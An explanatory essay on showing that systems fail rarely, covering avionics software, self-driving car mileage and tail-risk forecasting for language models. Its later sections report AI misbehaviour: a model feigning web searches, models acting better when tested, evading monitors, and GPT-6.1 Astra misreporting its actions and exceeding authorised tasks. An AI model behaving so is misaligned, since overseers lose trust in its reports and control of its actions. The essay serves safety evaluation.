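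Testing copies in parallel does help, because software does not wear out and its failures depend on its inputs. Running 10,000 machines for an hour can be as informative as running one machine for 10,000 hours, provided every copy runs the same version and receives different, realistic inputs. Parallel testing misses faults that build up over time, such as a timer that overflows after 200 days of continuous running. Butler and Finelli also note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. With ten copies, three billion hours of testing would take 34,000 years.

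Even a whole fleet would not fly enough hours before retirement to confirm, by counting failures, that one system had met the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a system at the limit has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flying hours, a thirtieth of what the bound requires. The limit is therefore reasonable for passengers, because each aircraft has many such systems and their risks add up.

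### Three ways to shorten the test

If a system seldom has to act, testers can feed it inputs much faster than it would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that at a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing. This approach could work for an emergency shutdown system, but a flight-control computer processes ten or more inputs every second and can seldom be run faster than real time.

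Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

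A developer can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, however, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Networks in an ensemble can similarly share errors because they learn from the same data.

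Testing cannot easily establish independence either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at three in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

### An even chance of the same again

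The zero-failure bound rules out high failure rates, but it does not give the probability that the system will survive a further period of use. To calculate that, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, for the unknown failure rate. The test result then makes the rates that fit it more probable and the others less probable.

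Let λ be the failure rate per hour. The chance of running t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀), which is high if λ is small and low if it is large. To represent an observer who knows nothing, Littlewood and Strigini gave every value of λ equal weight. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability density of λ is

t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this distribution gives

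t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 9% chance of another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million. A system must first run for a billion hours in testing without a failure to have a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

This agrees with the zero-failure bound. The same distribution gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀. If λ were 3/t₀, the chance of another t₀ hours without failure would be only 5%, but λ is probably lower, and averaging over the whole distribution gives 50%.

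Littlewood and Strigini concede that the equal weighting is unrealistic. It treats a failure rate between one and two per hour as just as likely as a rate between zero and one, which no experienced engineer would accept for finished aircraft software. They therefore asked what prior belief would justify an even chance of running a million hours without failure after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing. In their example, the observer would have to put that chance at 46% before the test. The test would add four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence would come from the prior belief.

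### What could justify a strong prior

One possible basis is the record of the development method. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes without a failure. Each success would also have to be a system known to meet the billion-hour limit, and nobody has a list of such systems.

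The new system must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. Developers of learned systems can partly address this by repeating the same training procedure with new seeds, as often as their budget allows. But networks that differ only in their seeds can have the same test score and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so using the same training method is weak evidence about rare failures.

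Simple designs, small changes to trusted systems and separate safety mechanisms can strengthen a prior. A mathematical proof can too, for the property it covers. Littlewood and Strigini add that the proof may contain an error, and that its description of the system and its surroundings may not match reality.

Aviation authorities certified software without a demonstrated failure rate. The industry's guidance document, DO-178B, set out good development practices but gave no numerical target for software errors, because no method could support one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so stricter targets required separate protection. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible.

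Limiting how much depends on the software seems the sounder policy, where the design allows it. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether such strict software targets are necessary, but accepts that testing alone cannot show that avionics software meets them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that some engineers had used arguments like theirs to defend certification without numbers. They had intended the arguments to show how much confidence was justified, and they never proposed one limit for all software.

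### Test mileage for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a less demanding safety target than airliners because human drivers kill people fairly often. In 2013 road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

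If no one dies, the answer comes directly from the zero-failure bound:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough for statistical conclusions about safety.

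A safe car could easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate, the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 78%. Even at a tenth of the human rate, the chance is about 26%.

Once deaths occur, the tester has to compare the car's death rate with the human rate, which takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock considered a car that is 20% safer than human drivers. In five billion miles, it would cause about 43 deaths, compared with 54 at the human rate. The difference of 11 is about 1.65 times the typical random variation in a count of 43, just enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided comparison. The fleet of 100 cars would need more than 225 years to drive that far.

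Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers injure someone about every 1.3 million miles. Testers can therefore detect a large difference in injury rates after a few million miles, long before they can compare death rates.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company that has designed and checked its cars carefully may object that the figure of 275 million miles leaves out everything it knew before the road test. A Bayesian prior can include that knowledge, but few people could justify a complete probability distribution for the death rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements that the evidence can support, then uses the prior that fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the final claim.

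Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, a company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate and is 90% confident that it has achieved this. As long as no deaths have occurred, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the company's goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where cars more dangerous than human drivers are hardest to detect.

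The odds that the goal has been met therefore start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence, they must reach 19 to 1. Over n miles without a death, they are multiplied by

e^((h − g) × n)

where h is the human death rate per mile and g is the goal. Solving for n gives 69 million miles. The table shows how the answer depends on the starting confidence. The figures for 50% and 95% follow from the same formula.

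| Confidence before the road test | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts with 95% confidence needs no road test, because their prior belief already contains the conclusion. The method makes explicit how the result depends on prior belief, but it doesn't justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simple safety systems that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

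Under the formula of Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the requirement for a company with 90% starting confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The prior allows for rates as low as one death in 10^15 miles, and after a death the most pessimistic choice puts all the favourable belief at that rate. A death would be almost impossible at such a low rate, so it counts heavily against that belief. An assessor who could defend a more detailed prior would need fewer miles, but the example shows that the saving can disappear after one fatal crash.

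The records must also identify which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can intervene when the main driving system is about to do something dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce dangerously optimistic claims. But the kind of failure can be hard to determine. If the car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to know whether braking was necessary.

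### What driverless miles can settle

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. It reported driving 127 million miles with no human driver through September 2025. That is enough to compare its rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, but not its rate of deaths.

In 2024 the US death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers the zero-failure requirement to 250 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would average about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles. It would have no deaths over that distance 22% of the time, and two deaths about as often.

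At the 2013 injury rate, the same distance would produce about 98 reported injuries. Suppose a driverless fleet had 20 separate injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100. The 95% interval for a count of 20 is about 12 to 31, so the true reduction would be between 69% and 88%. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers shows a reduction of roughly 80% in injury crashes. A reduction that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but whether it measures the car's driving depends on whether the comparison is fair.

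A fair comparison needs human drivers on the same kinds of road, because the national average includes rural highways and winter storms where a city taxi may never drive. It also needs to count the same crashes for both. A company may report every minor collision, while human drivers leave many unreported, so its crash rate can look too high by comparison. Excluding crashes that another driver caused lowers the company's rate unfairly unless the human figures exclude them too. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. Waymo collects its own data and chooses many of these adjustments, so its results need independent checking.

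Fewer injury crashes also do not guarantee fewer deaths. Both often fall together, since many deaths result from more severe versions of crashes that injure people. But a learned system might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still fail in a rare situation that is usually fatal, and this fault would barely show up in injury data.

In an exchange reproduced in Ladkin's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman calls Kalra and Paddock's calculation dated, because later work has found many other reasons why such statistics might fail to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Ladkin regrets that their paper cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same kind of argument for aircraft more than 20 years earlier.

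Driving many miles on public roads also exposes the public to the system under test. Salako and Muhammad describe one response, in which a company first deploys a few cars and adds more only as failure-free operation supports a longer prediction. This limits the harm while confidence is low, although the early passengers and pedestrians are still exposed when the cars' safety is less certain.

### Retrained networks

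A test record applies only to the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the new version for a long time without a failure.

Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so its effects are harder to contain than those of a repair to a few lines of code. A network retrained to recognise fallen cyclists may also respond differently to pushchairs. Miles driven with the old version still count as some evidence if the developer can argue that the new version is at least as safe, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much they count. The table assumes the same 90% starting confidence as before and 69 million death-free miles with the old version, which are enough for 95% confidence that it was no worse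 than a human driver. The last row applies their formula to a developer who thinks the new version is no more likely than not to be an improvement.

| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |
| 50% | about 300 million |

A doubt of only 1% requires 19 million miles of test driving. A company that released a new network every month would need more than 1,000 cars driving nonstop to cover that distance before each release.

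If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is because testing of the old version started from 90% confidence that it was 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor has not claimed this for the new version. The old miles cannot rule out that the old version was excellent and its replacement is dangerous. If the company can defend the original 90% confidence for the new version too, it would do better to restart the test and drive 69 million miles.

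If a simple emergency system prevents most deaths, and retraining the network does not change that system, the overall death rate may hardly change. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to defend assuming a constant rate as a first approximation. The argument requires evidence that the emergency system also catches the new network's mistakes, which may differ from the old network's.

Developers might instead point to steady improvement, such as human drivers taking over from the car less often. This may show that the car handles common difficulties better, while the rare failures that kill people stay the same or get worse. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) studied how often drivers took over from Waymo's cars during 51 months of testing and software updates. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend extrapolating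 such trends for planning but not for safety decisions.

### Roads that change

Even if the car stays the same, its operational profile can change. Suppose a car causes one death per 100 million miles on dry roads and ten on ice. With 1% of its miles on ice, the overall rate is 1.09 per 100 million, the same as for human drivers in 2013. If the company expands to a colder city and ice makes up 10% of the car's miles, the rate becomes 1.9.

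If the company knows the rate on each surface, it can recalculate the average. Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for moving to a city where the rates are uncertain as for releasing a new version. If the company is 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million death-free miles there.

For some changes in driving conditions, there is no earlier record from which to recalculate the failure bound. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe roads as an open environment that nobody can fully specify and that can change in ways the designers never considered. A new type of electric scooter or an unfamiliar layout of roadworks may appear after the test ends. The zero-failure bound covers only conditions like those in the test, so a company has to keep collecting evidence for as long as the cars are in service.

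### Simulation and scenario tests

Simulation offers far more miles than road testing, at much lower cost. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 36 times the distance that Kalra and Paddock required. This would largely solve the problem if simulated miles were as good as real ones.

A simulator can also skip the uneventful driving. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles. Simulating 1,000 such encounters without a collision gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance of a collision in each, or three collisions per billion miles from this cause. Establishing the same limit on the road would take a billion miles. Importance sampling is a general form of this idea, in which testers make dangerous cases more common and then reduce their weight to match their real frequency.

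The calculation depends on the one-in-a-million frequency. If such encounters are ten times as common, the limit on collisions is ten times as high. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, criticise simulation methods for lacking a systematic way to choose the distribution of test cases or decide when to stop. The mixture of test cases affects the score even on an easy task. In an example in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test of mostly cats and 86% on a test of mostly dogs. On the actual mixture of cats and dogs in Germany, it would score 90.7%.

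A list of scenarios must also include every important kind of danger. Testers can take scenarios from crash reports, but a driverless car may have accidents that no human driver would. For example, a network might misclassify a stop sign partly covered by a sticker, which a person would easily recognize. If the list leaves out such signs, passing every scenario gives no upper bound on the risk from them.

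The simulated world must resemble the real one in every way that affects the car. If the simulated cameras never face low sun through a dirty lens, simulating more miles or more varied traffic won't show how the car handles it. Someone who is only 99% sure that the simulator includes everything important cannot become more than 99% sure of the car by running more simulations, unless there is other evidence for the remaining 1%. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about software in 2011, observing that as computers made long tests practical, the main doubts shifted from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the program checking the answers were correct.

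Developers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with road data. For common events such as hard braking, a few thousand miles may be enough. But checking the simulator's predicted death rate directly would take as many road miles as the simulation was meant to save. Simulation is more convincing when it finds a fault, because engineers can reproduce the situation on a closed track and see whether the real car fails too.

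## Rare behaviour in language models used at scale

If a language model answers 10,000 test prompts without a failure, the zero-failure bound allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is at most one failure a day would take about three billion failure-free tests, and a retrained model would need new ones. Unlike testers of cars, testers of language models can measure how likely a model was to fail on a prompt even when it gave an acceptable answer, and they can use these probabilities to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect.

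### Two layers of chance

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to an acceptable answer one time and a harmful one the next. In the first section, F(x) was 1 if a network failed on input x and 0 if it did not. For a language model, F(x) is the probability of failure on x, which can be any value from 0 to 1.

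Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Both have a 0.01% chance of failing on a randomly chosen prompt, so a test with one answer per prompt cannot distinguish them. A malicious user of the first model has to find one of the rare prompts that cause failure, while a user of the second can repeat any prompt 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

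In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The requests contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. The table compares the results with those from a single answer per request, produced by always choosing the most likely token.

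| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The result for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that. If they were equally common for all five models, they could account for a harmful result on at most 17.9% of any model's requests, so most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models would be real.

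### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict what would happen over tens or hundreds of thousands of queries. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

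If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, a tester can calculate the elicitation probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5 give 0.001. The calculation takes one pass through the network, even for a sentence the model would write only once in a billion attempts.

The queries with the largest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose that 99,999 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, and one query has a 2% chance. The single query contributes about 200 times as much risk as all the others combined. But many small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces the behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the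 combined risk as well as the highest single probability.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. It describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for one half. If one query in n has a score above s, they assume that for large n

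ln(1/n) = a × s + b

where a and b are constants. This straight line describes the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three distributions that the largest values of many kinds of data approach. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n. Their reason for expecting a Gumbel distribution is partly an analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the assumption needs experimental support.

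An example with two points instead of ten shows how the forecast works. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4, roughly representing the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase cuts it by a third of its current value. For 10,000 queries the exponent is 2.67, which gives a probability of 0.2%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a test whose highest value was only 10^−5.

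| Queries | Forecast of highest elicitation probability | Forecast if the highest test value is 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 2% |

One unusual query can therefore change the forecast for 100,000 queries by a factor of about 50. Fitting ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity as a weakness. The last row extends the line by a factor of a million. They tested the method over a factor of a thousand at most, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

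### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, intended to draw out instructions. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that several Claude models would give a particular harmful answer, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. With larger tests of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

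Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The direction of the error also matters, because underestimating the risk gives false reassurance. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

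Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%, were off by a factor of about six, whereas those based on a bell curve were off by a factor of several thousand. A bell curve fits the many ordinary queries well, but small errors in its shape lead to very large errors far out in the tail.

A model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that would indicate such instructions. In some cases, no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with the keyword, but a later query did. The method predicted 75% of these cases, so a developer relying on it would have missed the rest.

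The study also covered ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The average error of the study's forecasts rose to 0.14 where no test instructions had pushed the probability above one half, the cases where a forecast is most useful. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

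### Estimating the risk of one prompt

The probability of a fixed sentence is cheap to calculate but covers only one form of harm, while drawing thousands of answers covers more and costs much more. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which testers of self-driving cars also use to make dangerous cases more common. They build an unsafe version of the model by comparing its internal values on safe and unsafe text, and adding the average difference while it writes. They then draw answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

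probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the right rate of 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

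In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. The unsafe version also has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, a sample of a few hundred answers will usually not include that failure. To keep the two versions close, Angell and colleagues mix the original model's probabilities back in, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

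The researchers checked the method on the 313 harmful requests by comparing estimates from 1,000 weighted answers with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the two generally agreed. But 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to check a rate far below one in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests for which those answers contained no harm. Some of their published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. Importance sampling theory supports such low estimates, but no direct test has confirmed them.

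Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed how likely a model was to give a harmful answer. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to bypass refusals. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide even to prompts with the same meaning.

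Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. This test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. Real users will also ask about subjects that no tester included.

### Searching a defined set of prompts

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study models whose weights and probabilities are secret. They sample prompts rather than repeated answers to the same prompt. A program draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small public model to convert them into a 40-token prompt. This gives every possible prompt a fixed probability, but few of the prompts are likely to resemble ordinary questions.

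Researchers studied extremely long answers and endless repetition, two failures that waste computing time. To estimate how often an answer reaches 20,000 tokens, they start with 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. They then vary the random numbers behind these prompts, keeping only changes that leave the answer above the top 100's cutoff length, until they have 1,000 prompts again. They repeat the process, starting each round from the prompts that produced the longest tenth of answers in the round before.

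For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the successive length thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the fourth set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. The same number of independent prompts would have produced only about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

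Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary random sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. The average estimates all fell within the 95% intervals from ordinary sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

The estimates also depend heavily on the artificial set of prompts. Changing the small model that generates the prompts altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

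### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, addressed the choice of prompts more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In a method they call deployment simulation, they took random conversations that users had held with an earlier model, with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then measured how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

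The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one and that the simulated setting matches the real product. Williams and colleagues tested both assumptions by comparing forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The data excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

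When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the categories that OpenAI's older safety tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so they do not represent ordinary use.

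Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption that nothing would change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in eight of those.

Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had carried out a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removed any difference in users' requests. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulated setting had caused them. They estimate that without the setting's flaws, the largest error in any category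 would have been about 2.5-fold.

Outside researchers can try a weaker version of the method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to separate common problems from uncommon ones.

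Deployment simulation uses realistic prompts but is likely to miss very rare behaviour. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. Researchers could apply extreme-value forecasts to replayed conversations, and Jones and colleagues suggest building their test sets from past use. This approach would still depend on future use resembling past use.

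### What can make a forecast wrong

The most basic problem is new kinds of input. Jones and colleagues tested only larger numbers of queries from the same source. Attackers change their wording when a model refuses, and users try new tasks when a product gains new features. If a new kind of request makes up 1% of a billion daily queries and the model fails on one in 1,000 such requests, that adds 10,000 failures a day, which a line fitted to the old requests would not predict.

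Long tasks give a model more chances to fail. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. If each of 300 calls has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one harmful action during the task is about 0.3%. The calls are seldom independent, since a mistaken deletion can change the results of later calls.

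Testers also cannot run an unreleased agent on live systems to find out what damage it would do. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the results of tool calls, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the relevant code, a database of past results and read-only access to some services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A third model was asked which of two records was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator worked without these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% means that the third model could not tell the records apart. However, the simulator and the model judging it were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same unrealistic details.

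A judge's errors distort the measured failure rate more as failures become rarer. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. It will flag about 11 answers per 100,000, and ten of them will be harmless. Missed failures are harder to notice. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so if it missed half of all deceptive replies each time, the forecast would match the rate measured after release, but both would be half the true rate.

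A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it does in use. Every estimate also applies only to the model tested, because another run of the same training procedure may produce a model that behaves differently.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, planned for October, because of how it behaved. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

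According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up on difficult tasks. Persistence can conflict with respect for limits, since an agent that keeps looking for a way round obstacles may treat a missing permission as another one. A developer who measured only the share of tasks completed might have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as a clear advance.

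The K2 Team discarded branches of its training because of their loss, whereas OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed tests of its conduct. The model was only partly discarded, since Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with better results on professional work, but gives no figures for how often the new model exceeds its authority.

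Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but does not name them. Without the rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell below the required standard or how much GPT-6.2 improved on it. If OpenAI used the same tests to guide the repairs, passing them is weaker evidence than passing new ones.

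### Combining tests with other evidence

To justify a release, a developer has to connect test results to a claim about how the system will behave in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

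OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor of GPT-6.1, includes several kinds of evidence that such an argument could use. OpenAI tested whether the model obeyed restrictions and avoided deceiving users, and applied deployment simulation to its own staff's coding work. It also studied how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour, including when the model tried to evade the monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the independent organisation Apollo Research contributed outside evaluations.

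These kinds of evidence can support a stronger claim together than separately. Suppose that a model completes 100,000 representative tasks without a harmful action, which puts an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the rate of such actions, and that a monitor stops 99% of harmful actions before they do damage. Since only 1% get past the monitor, the upper limit on the rate of actions that do damage is 3 in 10 million. Testing alone would require 10 million tasks without a failure to establish the same limit.

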